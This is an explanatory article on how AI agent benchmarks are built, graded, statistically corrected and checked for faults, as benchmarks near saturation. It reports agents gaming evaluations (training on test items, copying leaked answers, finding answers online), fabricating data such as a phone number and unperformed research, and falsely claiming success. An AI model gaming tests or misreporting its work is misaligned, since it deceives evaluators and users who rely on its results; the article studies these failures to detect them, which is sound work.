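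The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56% and that no model solved the most complex tasks. The same model rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Even the best AI versions of gotree failed one of the 2,001 tests, which involved a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers these versions near-perfect, but they count as failures under the benchmark's rule.

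The original programs are open source, so models may have seen their code in training. But models rebuilt several programs that they showed no signs of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they seemed to have memorised, which suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for their success.

MirrorCode tasks start with a working copy of the finished program, which few software projects have. This leaves out the work of deciding what a program should do, and a program that nobody could maintain would still pass. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* urges METR to add longer tasks to its time-horizon suite. METR's side replied that it had tried this with MirrorCode, but that the tasks were less representative of those already in the suite.

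### Optimisation tasks

Designers can also set a task with a measurable goal and no fixed endpoint. AlgoTune measures how much AI systems can speed up numerical programs. If a calculation takes ten seconds and a model's version gets the same result in two, the model has made it five times as fast, and a later model could still do better. Grading requires only a timer and a check that the results are correct.

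Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, apply this idea to AI research. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, and ten hours on one graphics chip. The full test combines four base models with seven benchmarks. Its average gives each benchmark a weight proportional to

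1 / (score after the developers' own post-training − score of the base model)

The developers' post-training raised scores by 83.5 points on a test of calling software functions and by 27.5 points on competition mathematics. A point gained in mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as a point gained on the function-calling test.

| Model tested | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5% |
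| Base model shown a few examples, without training | 18.1% |
| Model trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Model trained by its developers | 51.1% |

The agent tripled the base model's score, but showing the base model some examples, without any training, produced about two thirds of that gain.

The developers' 51.1% is a baseline that agents could exceed. On function calling, one agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to a score of 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google was building an all-round assistant, while the agent had to improve only one score. PostTrainBench doesn't test whether an agent can improve many abilities at once or decide which ones matter.

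Some agents trained on the test questions or submitted a model that someone else had already trained. Rank and colleagues use an AI judge to detect such runs and give them the base model's score, so the result also depends on how well the judge works. Developers can also train for the test in more legitimate ways. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a way to produce many post-training tasks and train agents on them. Precise scoring makes this training practical, and future gains on PostTrainBench may partly reflect practice on tasks of the same form.

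### Judges who already grade people

When no program can grade a task, evaluators can turn to people who already judge that kind of work. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, secondary-school students write proofs. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, explains that two judges mark each proof using a detailed rubric, which they revise when unexpected approaches turn up. In 2025 the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria. Google's solutions were anonymous and earned a gold-medal score.

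The evaluators benefited from decades of experience without having to design a grading process. Epoch AI suggests also submitting AI work to scientific conferences, law reviews and short-story contests. Their judgments would probably be less reliable, because judges agree much more about whether a proof works than about whether a paper deserves publication. Reviewers are also scarce in some fields, although Burnham thinks AI companies could pay for their time. This approach can't test work that people don't already submit to judges, and annual contests give only one result a year.

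Recent top scores on other human-graded tests are still well below the maximum. Scale Labs ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on the Remote Labor Index at 21.25%, or 51 of the 240 projects, one project more than GPT-6 Astra.

Experts can also make research easier to judge by writing down minimum requirements in advance. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up studies, along with conditions that any good paper on each idea must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. 114 of them failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. A paper could meet all the conditions and still be of little value, and the test will become less informative once agents start passing it.

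### One real project, observed closely

CRUX, a collaboration of 17 researchers, gives an agent a single real-world project and observes how it performs. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) describes the first experiment, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded if the app was published, and the researchers also counted how often it needed help that should have been unnecessary.

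The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent checked for a decision every five minutes, which brought the total cost to about $1,000. It needed help once, when it couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which the researchers noticed only later. Apple approved the app despite the false number and a sound switch that doesn't work, so publication alone would have been a poor measure of the work's quality.

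A single run can't show how often an agent would succeed, since an agent with a 5% success rate could still succeed on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such experiments are unsuitable for comparing models, and that human help makes the result harder to interpret. Records of long projects can also contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), too many for anyone to read in full. But one success is enough to give an early warning. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

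### Whether tests can still show what a model cannot do

These tests can be very expensive to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running 30 models on HELM, a broad suite of language tests, cost roughly $100,000, or about $3,300 per model. A single attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. In July, The Information reported that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown predicted models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely. Evaluators can run many attempts in parallel, but they can't make any one of them finish sooner.

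*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, written by a METR employee in a personal capacity, treats the shortage of hard tests as a safety problem. AI developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that it lacks certain dangerous abilities, so they need tests that it fails. Anthropic had used test scores to show that its earlier models could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top scores on those tests, so Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said that the model could not do the job. The essay warns that human baselines for new long tasks could cost over $1 million. It also predicts that if progress continues at the current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models.

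Burnham is more optimistic, because benchmarks have seemed exhausted at least twice before. Models at about the level of GPT-4 mastered simple language tasks, and reasoning models later mastered some mathematics tests quickly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, remained useful for about two years, even after reasoning models arrived. Burnham recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest of a benchmark. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, guesses that AI tools roughly double the speed of building tests, but also says that models had mastered many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its release.

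GPQA cost around $100,000, or about $4,200 for each month it remained useful. A test that cost $1 million and lasted six months would cost $167,000 a month, 40 times as much. An academic group could hardly afford that, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI easily could. The largest developers are likely to run short of time and qualified people before they run short of money.

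Part of the disagreement is about what tests are for. To compare models or track progress, an evaluator can use any meaningful task that some models fail. To rule out a danger, the evaluator needs a task that every dangerous model could do. Unsolved mathematics problems don't qualify, because a model might fail to find a Hadamard matrix and still be able to break into a power company's network. So there could be many unsaturated benchmarks in 2027, as Burnham expects, and the essay's prediction could still come true. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* adds that if a model can improve at a task through repeated attempts, testing it before release does not show the limit of what it can do afterwards.

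The pessimistic view would gain support if developers relied more on staff surveys, or if models kept mastering new tests before their designers finished them. The essay's prediction would be wrong if the leading models of mid-2027 still failed a 2026 test despite ample time and money, and that failure were good evidence that they lacked a particular dangerous ability. Burnham's broader optimism requires only that some affordable tests outlast the next jump in ability and predict how models perform in real work. The Remote Labor Index is a promising candidate. A year after the index's release, the best agent still fails almost four fifths of its projects, although the top score has risen more than eightfold.

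## How to check an evaluation before trusting its scores

A model may fail a hard test because it lacks the ability or because the test is broken, and the score looks the same either way. Outsiders found many of the faults in τ-bench, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam after developers had published scores on those benchmarks. Designers can find many of these faults before release with fairly cheap checks. The procedure below combines checks that various teams have used, starting with the cheap ones, because there is little point in paying experts to grade work on tasks that don't run.

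| Step | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim the score should support | Tasks or tests that don't fit the claim | Faults inside a task or grader |
| 2. Run a reference solution | Broken environments, tests that reject a known solution | Tests that reject other right solutions, a wrong reference |
| 3. Run an agent that does nothing | Tasks that take no work to pass | Wrong work that isn't empty |
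| 4. Submit plausible wrong solutions | False acceptances | Mistakes nobody thought of |
| 5. Submit varied right solutions | False rejections | Methods nobody thought of |
| 6. Have several people mark a blind sample | Unclear tasks and criteria | Mistakes the markers share |
| 7. Compare the automated grader with them | The grader's usual error rates | Rare errors, different rates for other models |
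| 8. Read transcripts of surprising passes and failures | Leaked answers, cheating, failing tools | Faults behind results that look normal |
| 9. Publish versions and corrections | Faults that outsiders notice | Faults in material the designer keeps private |

### Testing the tasks and the grader

Suppose a company builds a benchmark of 200 bookkeeping tasks. Each task gives an agent a small firm's accounts and describes an error to correct, such as an invoice entered twice. The company wants to claim that an agent can correct a reported error without damaging the rest of the accounts. When it writes this claim down, it notices that the grader checks only the entries that should change, so it adds a check that all the other entries stayed the same. It also notes that the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent can find errors that nobody has reported.

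The reference solutions for eight tasks fail. In five of those tasks the accounting software doesn't start, and in the other three the grader expects an old tax rate. The company repairs all eight. The reference solution for another task records a refund in the wrong month, but it passes because the company used that same solution to produce the expected accounts.

An agent that does nothing passes 14 tasks because the customer in each is mistaken and the accounts are already correct. The benchmark therefore has the same weakness as τ-bench's airline tasks. The company now also requires the agent to give an explanation, which a model judge checks, and the do-nothing agent's score falls to zero.

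A bookkeeper then writes a plausible wrong solution for each of 40 randomly chosen tasks, such as deleting the duplicate invoice but leaving its payment in place. The grader accepts six of these wrong solutions. A second bookkeeper solves the same 40 tasks without seeing the reference solutions, and the grader rejects five correct results, mostly because it accepts only one correcting entry where two would work equally well. The company repairs the tests and then checks them on new solutions, because the repairs were made to fit the old ones. Even if the grader rejects all 40 new wrong solutions, it could still be accepting about 7% of such work. Real agents may also make mistakes that neither bookkeeper would think of.

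### Correcting the score for grader errors

An agent now attempts the 200 tasks, and the grader passes 124, or 62%. To measure the grader's errors, the company runs the same agent on 100 spare tasks of the same kind. Three bookkeepers mark the results without seeing the grader's verdicts or one another's. The company mixes in some work by professionals to check whether the bookkeepers mark too strictly, as METR did with the maintainers. The bookkeepers disagree about 12 of the agent's results, mostly because the instructions don't say how to date a correction. The company clarifies the instructions and takes the majority's verdict.

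By that standard, the agent succeeded on 60 of the spare tasks and failed on 40. The grader rejected 6 of the 60 successes and accepted 4 of the 40 failures, so both the false acceptance rate a and the false rejection rate b are about 10%. Solving the earlier equation for the true success rate gives

corrected score = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

which is (0.62 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.10), or 65%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues also give its variance:

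[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + s² b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

Here p is the observed rate on n tasks, s is the corrected score, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failed and successful results that people marked. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from uncertainty in a and b. Dividing by (1 − a − b)² magnifies all three.

| Method | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
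| Observed rate, with no correction | 62% | 55% to 69% |
| Corrected, if a and b were known exactly | 65% | 57% to 73% |
| Corrected, with a and b from the 100 marked results | 65% | 54% to 76% |
| The bookkeepers' marks alone | 60% | 50% to 70% |

The correction removes a bias, but here it gives a wider range than the bookkeepers' marks alone. With these error rates, the corrected score would be more precise only if the benchmark had more than 400 tasks. Another method starts from the bookkeepers' pass rate and adds some or all of the difference between the grader's pass rates on all 200 tasks and on the 100 the bookkeepers marked. Adding the full difference would give an estimate of 60% + (62% − 58%), or 64%.

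The company could save more by using the same a and b for other models, but this is risky. Suppose a better model, with a true success rate of 70%, uses unusual methods that the grader rejects 20% of the time. Its observed rate will be 59%, and correcting this with the first model's error rates gives 61%. The correction makes the better model look 4 points worse than the first, compared with 3 points in the uncorrected scores.

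Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which using one set of judge error rates for two models gave a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. On biology questions, the judge's value of 1 − a − b, where a and b are its error rates, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − a − b separately for each model.

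Measuring a and b separately takes many more human marks. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 points between two experimental conditions. Correcting each condition separately reduced this to 3.2 points, but with only 48 marked results per condition, the range ran from −14.6 to 19.7, too wide to show which condition scored higher.

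### More tasks and more runs

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends on which tasks the designer happened to include. If an agent would succeed on 60% of all tasks of a given kind, its score on a random sample of n tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/n). The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 13.6 percentage points with 50 tasks and 4.3 with 500.

Rerunning the agent on the same tasks reduces only the error from variation between runs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* that differences between tasks produced 78% of the variance in one agent's scores, and differences between runs 22%. The table applies this split to an agent with a 60% success rate.

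| | Margin for all tasks of this kind | Margin for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | ±13.6 points | ±6.4 points |
| 50 tasks, five runs each | ±12.3 points | ±2.8 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | ±4.3 points | ±2.0 points |
| 500 tasks, five runs each | ±3.9 points | ±0.9 points |

Repeated runs help show whether a change to an agent improved its results on a fixed set of tasks, but they show much less about how it would handle other tasks. With a limit of 250 attempts, running each of 250 tasks once gives a margin of error of 6.1 points for the wider population of tasks, half the margin from running each of 50 tasks five times.

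Repeating each task also measures an agent's reliability, which adding more tasks can't do. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems per attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Setting the model's temperature (which controls randomness in its choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation.

Complex tasks may need to be run more times. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, found that scores varied most between runs on tasks involving several applications. On one expense-claim task, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. NIST recommends statistical models that estimate this variation along with each task's difficulty, and has tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

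These margins are correct only if the tasks are independent. If 20 of the bookkeeping tasks use the same firm's accounts, a model that misunderstands those accounts may fail all 20. Evaluators can allow for this by treating related tasks as a group. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers and calculates uncertainty by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs.

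### What transcripts reveal

The bookkeeping company next reads the transcripts behind odd-looking results, such as a long task that the agent passed in a few steps. It finds that 20 tasks include a folder with the firm's final audited accounts, and that the agent has been copying the corrections from it. The company deletes the folder and reruns those tasks. The agent passes 7 instead of 15, which lowers its total to 116 out of 200, or 58%, and its corrected score to 60%. Blind marking could not have caught this, because the copied entries were correct.

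Researchers have found similar problems in established benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They used an AI tool to search the transcripts and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases, agents had found a benchmark's answers online. The official software for running agents on τ-bench also included real test items among its worked examples, so the team had to discard runs it had already paid for.

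On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacles may not have caused all of these failures, because successful agents may have met them too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing how often a problem occurs in passes and in failures. It also recommends having people check an AI tool's labels on transcripts that weren't used to develop the tool's instructions.

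Kirgis and colleagues reviewed attempts by 13 agents at the airline tasks in τ-bench, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. With the faulty tasks removed, the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five trials rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

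The increase alone doesn't show that the removed tasks were faulty. The two averages imply that agents completed those tasks in all five trials only about 1.6% of the time, so removing 25 sound tasks that were equally hard would have raised the score just as much. The claim that the tasks were faulty depends on the team's manual check of each one. The team was also looking for good work that the grader had failed, so it had no reason to remove tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

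Transcripts can also show differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were roughly the same.

In another case, a newer model's results looked good enough for an Anthropic engineer to prepare a report on its improved ability. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, the transcripts showed that the model habitually limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the testing software. Much of the improvement disappeared after the engineer fixed the defect.

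One objection to transcript review is that AI tools have to do most of the reading, and someone then has to evaluate those tools. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than doing the original task. That seems right for a copied file or a crashed browser, but it is less convincing for a subtle error in a research project, which a reviewer may be no better at noticing than the agent was.

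### Publishing corrections and following guidance

The bookkeeping company publishes version 1.1 with a list of its repairs. It reports an observed score of 58% and a corrected score of 60%, with a range of 49% to 71%. It also reruns older models so that readers don't compare scores across versions. Outsiders can check the correction if the company releases the bookkeepers' marks, but releasing every transcript could put the answers into future training data. Kirgis and colleagues therefore suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known faults.

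Much of the guidance that appeared in 2026 covers simpler tests than this one. In January, NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for public comment, covering how to choose benchmarks, run them and report results. More specific advice came in July from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring in advance, inspect test items by hand, and compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards testing abilities that machines score easily.

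The network's guide doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret results. It refers readers to other sources, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist, for the special problems of testing agents. Anthropic's engineering guide does cover agents and recommends several trials per task.

### Whether validity figures can be multiplied

The nine steps produce separate findings about tasks, environments and graders. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes combining them into one number:

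overall validity ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the ability being tested, V₂ measures how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ measures how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. If validity falls by 30%, 20% and 25% at the three stages, the limit is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.42. Caban advises against using a score for important decisions if the limit is 0.50 or less.

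Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound that assumes independent errors, not as a proved theorem. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the percentages are shares of the 200 bookkeeping tasks, so that 60 are badly designed, 40 run incorrectly and 50 receive the wrong grade. If these faults are independent, 84 tasks have none of them. That number falls to 50 if the faults never overlap, and rises to 140 if they overlap as much as possible, perhaps because vague instructions cause errors by both the simulated customer and the grader.

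When errors are correlated, the only guaranteed upper limit is the smallest of the three figures, here 0.70, not their product. Caban is right to worry about using one company's models to write the tasks, play the user and grade the work, since the models may share biases that inflate the figure for each stage. But multiplying the figures doesn't show whether this has happened.

Multiplying the success rates for each stage gives the exact share of sound tasks, even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each rate covers only the tasks that were sound up to that point. For example, if 140 of 200 tasks are well designed, 126 of those run correctly, and 120 of those get the right grade, the product is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%, which matches 120 out of 200. An auditor can skip the multiplication by following a random sample of tasks through every stage and counting the sound ones.

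Caban's V₁ is based on a distance between two distributions of tasks, V₂ is a correlation, and V₃ is a chance-corrected agreement statistic such as kappa, so none of the three is a share of sound tasks, either. The two graders in the example at the start agreed on 88% of repairs but had a kappa of 0.33, so the choice between raw agreement and kappa could by itself change the product by more than a factor of two.

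Caban could not calculate the product for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper. Most of their graders apply a fixed rule, so there is no second rater to compare for agreement. These graders still have false acceptance and false rejection rates, which evaluators can estimate by having people grade a sample.

Some of the V₁ values are also poorly supported. The value for τ-bench's shop tasks uses the do-nothing agent's 38% score from the airline tasks, although that agent scored 6% on the shop tasks. The value for SWE-bench Verified uses the share of leaderboard entries that changed rank as a measure of task quality. It also puts that share at 41%, but Yu and colleagues' count of 11 out of 45 gives 24%.

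In Caban's survey of evaluation practice, 26 of 55 papers reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the rate across the field may be lower.

### A trust layer for recorded scores

Sediqin and colleagues check individual passes instead of a whole benchmark. Their software reruns the benchmark's own grader on the saved output and traces whether the values in the answer came from real computation. It also compares the agent's final claim with the outcome and checks whether five more runs give consistent results. A pass counts as trusted only if it clears all four checks. The team tested five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional tasks, and five on Terminal-Bench.

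| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Grader did not confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| Answer not traced to real work | 31 | 19 |
| Serious false claim of success | 7 | 12 |
| Result varied between runs | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |
| Expected to clear all four if failures were independent | 22 | 81 |

The last row multiplies the pass rates of the four checks and comes close to the actual counts. Nobody could have predicted this, because the same pass rates would allow anything from 0 to 50 trusted passes on Agents' Last Exam. The checks also share evidence, since the test for false claims relies on the repeated grading. The close match therefore doesn't justify multiplying pass rates for other evaluations.

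The 77% of passes on Agents' Last Exam that failed the checks were not all false. Some failed only because nobody could rerun the grader offline, and excluding those brings the trusted share to 25.7%. The consistency check also rejects many real successes. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs, which makes its original pass untrusted even if the work was perfect. This rule is sensible for a claim about reliability, but it would badly understate an average success rate.

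The consistency check is unreliable with only five runs. In one round of testing, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In a separate round on 50 of those tasks, its results varied on 46.0%.

The evidence for the tracing check is better, at least for the cases it flags. The team examined all 63 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam that the check had marked as unearned, and agreed with the check every time. To see what the check misses, the team inserted correct answers into runs that the check had cleared. The check caught 36 of 38 answers that appeared without any source, but only 2 of 45 that a script had written into the output. An agent that hides a made-up value inside a program will therefore usually pass.
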